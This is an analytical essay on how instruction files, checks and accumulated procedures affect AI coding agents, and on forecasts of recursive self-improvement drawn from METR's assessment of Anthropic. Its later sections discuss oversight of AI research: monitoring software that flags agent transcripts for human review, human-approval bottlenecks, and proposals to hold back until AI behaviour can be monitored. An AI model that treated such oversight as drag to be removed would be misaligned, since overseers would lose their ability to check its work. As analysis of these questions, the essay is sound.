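Even a good rule has no effect if the agent ignores it. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) converts the lines of an instruction file into programs that check the agent's work. For example, the instruction file for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, bans one compile command. ContextCov puts a small script in front of that command, so an agent that tries it gets a message naming the rule it broke. Other checks search the code for banned patterns or forbidden dependencies between its parts. When a rule requires judgment, a model reviews the change but can only issue a warning.

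Sharma tested this on 300 tasks from 12 Python projects, using instruction files that a model had compiled from each project's documentation. One group of runs had only the file, another also had a second model reviewing the work, and a third had ContextCov.

| Method | Finished with no violations | Tasks solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file only | 67.0% | 53.0% | 328 seconds |
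| Review by a second model | 50.3% | 52.3% | 461 seconds |
| Automatic checks | 88.3% | 57.3% | 422 seconds |

The first column makes the automatic checks look better than they are, because the same checks gave the agent feedback and then counted its violations. The second column is better evidence, because the projects' own tests decided whether a task was solved. The gain of 13 tasks was statistically significant. Extra rounds of correction don't explain it, because the agent could have just as many with the reviewing model and solved slightly fewer tasks than with the file alone.

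The checks are also sometimes wrong. People who examined a sample of the violations found in existing code agreed with 83% of them, so about one in six was a false alarm. Sharma deliberately interprets vague rules strictly. For example, "Use pnpm", which names one package manager, blocks three others everywhere in the project, even if the rule's author meant it for one folder. On pylint, the project with the most checks (135), the agent solved three of six tasks with the file alone and none with ContextCov. Six tasks are too few to be conclusive, but the result is consistent with overly strict checks.

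### Whether the checks pile up too

The instruction files in Sharma's test totaled about 1,500 lines, and ContextCov turned them into 788 checks. A project that adopts the method has to maintain both. ContextCov links every check to the line it came from and regenerates the check when that line changes, but it doesn't record why anyone wrote the line.

It is easier to tell whether a check is still needed than whether a written rule is. If an agent never makes a mistake while a written rule against it is in place, the rule may be preventing the mistake or may be useless. A maintainer can find out by deleting the rule and keeping the check, because the check doesn't influence the agent until it fires. If it doesn't fire in 500 sessions, the mistake probably happens in fewer than 0.6% of sessions. That may be rare enough to drop a formatting check, but not a check that stops the agent from deleting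 a customer database.

Stored test cases can themselves cause a kind of ossification. Agents are somewhat random, so even a harmless edit will sometimes seem to break an old case. Suppose each case that passed before has a 1% chance of failing a rerun by chance. If the system rejects any edit that fails a case, a harmless edit has a 45% chance of being accepted when there are 80 cases. Once the agent has learned ten kinds of task and stored 800 cases, that chance falls to 0.03%. The system then rejects almost every change, even though the maintainer is no more cautious than before. To avoid this, the system has to rerun apparent failures, allow more failures as cases accumulate, or retire old cases. Testing each edit also requires running ten times as many cases.

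Recorded reasons also accumulate. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds them to harness evolution by storing each accepted edit with its rationale, the tasks it was supposed to fix and those it did fix. The proposer reads the complete record every round, so its own prompt gets longer with each accepted edit.

Old evidence can also become misleading. In *Recursive Organization Improvement*, Wang (2026) simulated teams that choose between ways of working and learn from the results. In a stable environment, teams that kept all their evidence averaged a value of 0.480 per task, against 0.452 for teams that started afresh. When the best way of working became the worst, the accumulated evidence delayed the teams' switch away from it. A new model can cause a similar reversal for an agent. If each comment also records which model failed, a maintainer knows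 which failures to replay when the model changes.

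## What the evidence implies for forecasts of recursive self-improvement

Forecasts of recursive self-improvement depend on how much AI already speeds up AI research and on whether that speed-up will compound. Accumulated procedures could affect both, since agents that do research rely on instructions, tools and code left by earlier researchers and agents. The main forecasts of November 2026 extrapolate from benchmark scores, productivity and the share of work that AI does. These measures reflect procedures only indirectly, because they record what a laboratory achieved with the rules and code it had at the time.

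### How fast research is speeding up

The most influential evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

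Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's calculation, which used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The 1.4 figure might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, making the recent rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

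METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had contributed in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. So people still make the main decisions, and the doubled pace is evidence that AI helps with research, not that each model is better than the last at improving AI. The AIDE² team tried to test whether models improve in this way, but the result was inconclusive.

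The pace of progress has nearly doubled before without AI doing much of the research. According to Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, the best score grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before. The change came in April 2024, about when laboratories began building reasoning models and relying more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. A new training method can therefore speed up progress as much as METR's estimate implies. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that METR had reasons for attributing most of the latest acceleration to AI, but that Anthropic redacted them. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

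Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether METR looked for delays caused by old code or approval rules, or how large it found them.

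In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the company's report put the central estimate just below two, and one of its leading indicators implied 1.97. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at a factor of two. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judges it plausible that the company's models had already crossed that threshold in July.

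### How much of the research AI does

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much AI research is done by AI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its July work records and sorted them into a hierarchy of categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

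By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

The jump to 26% may exaggerate how suddenly Claude improved. If Claude was already doing a large part of many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have moved many of them from collaborating to leading. The index also relies on one company's model to judge its own role.

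The work Claude leads also cannot explain the doubled pace by itself. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only $1/0.74 \approx 1.35$ times as fast. AI must also be speeding up much of the work it does with people, or leading work that matters more than its share of tasks suggests.

Measures of output are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that an eightfold rise implies researchers get more than twice as much done, though others at METR disagree. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Accumulation could mislead forecasters by making that assumption false. In the coding-rules experiment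 described earlier, one public set of rules made solutions 38% longer without increasing the number of tasks solved. If all of Anthropic's code had become that much longer, the eightfold increase would be less than sixfold after adjusting for length. Later agents would also have more code to read and maintain.

People's own estimates of their gains from AI also vary widely. The median respondent in METR's (2026) survey of AI users reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models.

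Cotra argues that a large gain of this kind is needed to explain a doubling of overall progress. A model's capability depends on training compute and on how efficiently training uses it. If compute isn't growing faster, efficiency has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding those improvements takes researchers' labor and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling labor alone multiplies progress by only $\sqrt{2}$, so labor has to rise by the square of the required acceleration, or four to nine times. Easy improvements also run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises her estimate to about ten times.

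This argument could hold even if much of the work is wasted. If a quarter of AI's work at Anthropic went into following obsolete instructions or working around old code, the company would need about 13 times the original labor from AI to get ten times as much useful work. METR's estimate would stay the same, because METR measured the resulting models, and any waste had already slowed their improvement.

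### What the forecasters conclude

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, uses METR's findings to forecast dates. It estimates that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. This is a little less than METR's twofold figure because METR didn't attribute all of the acceleration to AI.

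The group mainly forecasts when there will be a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. In August, the forecaster most optimistic about AI progress gave even odds of this happening before 2029. Now they all think it will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

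| What they extrapolated | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's research taste (roughly, its skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Employees' estimates of how much AI raises their productivity | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The productivity gain that comes with each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
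| The group's own model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use data from Anthropic and two use employees' estimates. The earliest date comes from a model that had predicted the latest evidence badly. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. Keeping only the runs that correctly predicted this speedup may select for the right assumptions, or for runs that reached the right number for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues investigated what had gone wrong with the model but reached no strong conclusion.

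Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had also recently changed the evidence they used. Earlier versions of their model relied on time horizons, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that nobody knows what length corresponds to fully automated coding. They added estimates based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up software engineers, and they preferred the speedup estimates. A measure of speed can miss accumulating complexity if engineers finish each task sooner but leave more complicated code for the next one.

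### A model of the feedback

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, which is a reason to concentrate on software. Forecasters often combine algorithms and hardware into effective compute. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines progress between two models as the increase in compute that developers would have needed to match the newer model with the older algorithms. If the newer model uses twice the compute and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same result, the increase is fourfold. Software capability, $A$, is the part of the increase that comes from better algorithms.

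In the standard growth model, $A$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = E^{\lambda}A^{-\beta},$$

where $E$ is research effort. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is usually less than one, because ten times as many researchers will duplicate some of one another's work and have to share the same computers. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements become harder to find.

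While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire them. If AI does it, better software also supplies more effort. In the simplest case $E = A$, and the growth rate becomes

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

Growth accelerates if $r = \lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1. Each improvement then makes AI enough better at research to more than offset the greater difficulty of finding the next one. If $r$ is below 1, software keeps improving but at a declining rate.

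Now suppose that procedures accumulate and use up a growing part of the effort, so that $E = A^{1-\delta}$. The condition for acceleration becomes

$$r(1-\delta) > 1.$$

With $r = 1.2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the left side is 1.08 and growth still accelerates, though more slowly. With $\delta = 0.25$, it is 0.9 and growth slows. The threshold is $\delta = 1/6$.

Even a moderate $\delta$ implies large losses in the long run. With $\delta = 0.25$, a hundredfold increase in capability provides only about 32 times as much useful effort, so 68% of the potential effort is wasted. After a thousandfold increase, 82% is wasted. By contrast, a laboratory that always wastes a quarter of its effort does research more slowly, but the condition for acceleration is still $r > 1$.

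The table compares these cases for $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, which give $r = 1.2$. Without any waste, the first doubling of software capability takes six months.

| Effect of procedures | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 months | 3.2 months | 45 months |
| One-off loss of 25% of effort | 7.1 months | 3.8 months | 53 months |
| Lasting drag, $\delta = 0.1$ | 6.1 months | 4.8 months | 54 months |
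| Lasting drag, $\delta = 0.25$ | 6.3 months | 8.6 months | 74 months |

The one-off loss is most noticeable at first, but each doubling still takes less time than the one before. With $\delta = 0.25$, drag adds only about ten days to the first doubling but almost two and a half years to all ten combined. A year of data from one laboratory is therefore unlikely to reveal a lasting drag.

Nobody has measured $\delta$. It depends on how fast procedures multiply and how much research effort each increase wastes. Suppose that $r = 1.2$ and that every doubling in the number of procedures wastes 10% of research effort. If the number of procedures doubles each time capability does, $\delta$ is about 0.15 and growth barely accelerates. If the number quadruples each time, $\delta$ is about 0.30 and growth slows. If regular cleanup keeps the number steady, $\delta$ is zero, however much time the existing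 procedures waste.

The experiments on instruction files don't supply these numbers. Going from no rules to 50 made no clear difference to how many programming tasks an agent solved. This suggests that doubling the number of rules does little harm, but the tasks were short, and the agent didn't have to build on its own earlier work.

The importance of drag also depends on $r$, which is uncertain too. If $r$ is 2, $\delta$ has to exceed 0.5 to stop acceleration. If $r$ is 0.9, growth slows even without drag. Drag from procedures can turn accelerating growth into slowing growth only when $r$ is above 1 and fairly close to it.

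A forecast that uses both $\beta$ and $\delta$ could count the same drag twice. Researchers estimate $\beta$ from past research, which people did in organizations that also had old code and too many rules. If those slowed the search for improvements, the estimate already includes their effect. So $\delta$ should cover only the additional drag when AI does the research. It would be negative if agents maintained their procedures better than people did.

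### Reasons to expect a lasting drag

Besides an instruction file, a laboratory's training code, tests, data filters and approval rules also govern how its research agents work, and all of these can accumulate.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (Hao He and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of lasting harm. It compared open-source projects that adopted the code editor Cursor with similar projects that didn't. The adopters wrote code several times as fast in the first month, but this gain had disappeared by the third. Warnings from programs that check code for likely faults rose by about 30%, and the complexity of the code rose by about 41%. Statistical analysis suggests that these lasting increases were a major cause of the later slowdown.

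If agents at an AI company have the same effect, early gains in speed could be larger than the long-term gains, and forecasters who extrapolate from how fast agents write code would predict too much progress. The study can't be used to estimate $\delta$, because it followed projects through one change of tools, while $\delta$ describes what happens each time capability doubles. Part of the increase in complexity probably came from projects having more code. And a developer's initial enthusiasm for a new tool may fade for reasons unrelated to the state of the code.

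The projects in the study adopted Cursor when its models were much weaker than today's. A current agent may write cleaner code or be able to simplify an earlier agent's code. But better models won't necessarily do this unless asked, and in Chakrabarti's experiments stronger maintainers accumulated more instructions than weaker ones.

Some of a laboratory's procedures are also far more expensive to test than a line in a prompt. Suppose researchers began filtering certain documents out of the training data because a model had become unstable. To find out whether the filter is still needed, they would ideally train one large model with it and another without it. They can try this on small models, but the instability may occur only in large ones. A company that doesn't want to risk an expensive training run will probably keep the filter.

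Review rules could become a bottleneck as agents do more work. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week for further checks, and that about 50 of the most urgent go to a person. If agents did ten times as much work and the same share went to people, people would have to read 500 a week, which is still manageable. But a rule that a person must approve every important experiment would be a serious constraint, because human approval can't grow with $A$ unless the company keeps hiring reviewers or asks them to check each experiment less thoroughly.

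Some rules are meant to slow research down. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on their models and not cross them until they can monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. If a laboratory waits for these reasons, its procedures are working as intended. Counting the delay as ossification would confuse a rule that slows research in exchange for safety with one that nobody needs any more. The AI Futures Project separates the two by assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown when it forecasts dates.

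### Reasons to expect little drag

New models make some old instructions unnecessary, so accumulating instructions doesn't have to mean more wasted work. When Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed old failures with a newer model, most didn't recur even without the fix. A laboratory could start each generation of agents with a short set of instructions and restore old ones only when their absence causes trouble. If models improve faster than outdated instructions accumulate, the share of effort wasted could fall.

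Agents can also test deletions much more easily than organizations can. Detecting small effects takes many runs, but an AI company has plenty of agents and its own computers. As models improve, they provide more labor for cleanup as well as for research, so the share of effort spent on cleanup, perhaps 10%, need not grow. This is the one-off loss in the growth model, and it doesn't change the condition for acceleration.

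The harness may also matter too little to affect the overall pace much. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists Kaplan's examples of gains made after the initial training on text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss after that initial training (loss measures error in predicting text, so lower is better), yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Kaplan attributes gains that loss can't measure to reinforcement learning. These gains are stored in a model's weights, so they don't leave a longer instruction file for the next model.

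This argument doesn't remove the drag entirely, because improvements in training methods still come from researchers and agents who use a harness. A bloated harness would slow the search for better training methods without making the methods worse. Kaplan's evidence therefore suggests that procedures matter mainly through $E$. Progress also depends on computers for experiments, so wasted labor slows it less than it would if labor were the only input. Under Cotra's square-root rule, losing 20% of researchers' labor would reduce the rate of improvement in algorithms by only about 11%.

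That figure covers only lost labor. Outdated procedures can also waste compute by making agents run pointless experiments. A required comparison with a model that nobody uses any more might take an agent two minutes to set up but occupy a thousand chips for a day. Procedures that require experiments therefore deserve more attention than long prompts do.

### Which forecasts would move

Suppose researchers found a lasting drag, with $\delta$ clearly above zero. The forecasts would be affected to very different degrees.

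| Forecast or estimate | Effect of a lasting drag |
|---|---|
| How fast Anthropic's models are improving now | None, because the measured pace already includes any drag |
| When AI will lead most AI research | Slightly later, if the drag grows soon enough to bend the recent trend |
| When a superhuman AI researcher will arrive | A little later if it is a year away, more if it is several years away |
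| How fast AI will improve after that | Slower, and growth could slow instead of accelerating if $r$ is only a little above 1 |
| Productivity gains inferred from the amount of code | Lower, because some of the code creates work for later agents |
| How many chips companies will buy | Almost none directly |

Predictions for 2027 would therefore change less than predictions for later years. Extrapolating from the past year requires only that the trend continue a little longer, and Anthropic achieved that trend with its existing code and rules. The AI Futures Project also considered a simple model by the forecaster Tom Davidson that predicts superintelligence in about a year. That prediction depends on a software-only singularity, in which better software keeps accelerating its own improvement without needing more hardware. A lasting drag would make that condition less likely to hold, and would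 also weaken Cotra's suggestion that today's acceleration could compound extremely rapidly.

If self-revision compounds instead, $\delta$ could be negative, because each generation of agents would inherit better tools and a better way of improving them. With $r = 1.2$ and $\delta = -0.1$, the left side of the condition rises to 1.32. Even an $r$ of 0.95, which would otherwise imply slowing growth, would produce acceleration, since $0.95 \times 1.1$ is about 1.05. The experiments so far give little reason to adopt a particular negative value, and the growth of instruction files gives little reason to adopt a positive one. Forecasters who include procedures should therefore mostly widen the range of growth rates they consider after AI takes over research, and they have much less reason to postpone the date when that happens.
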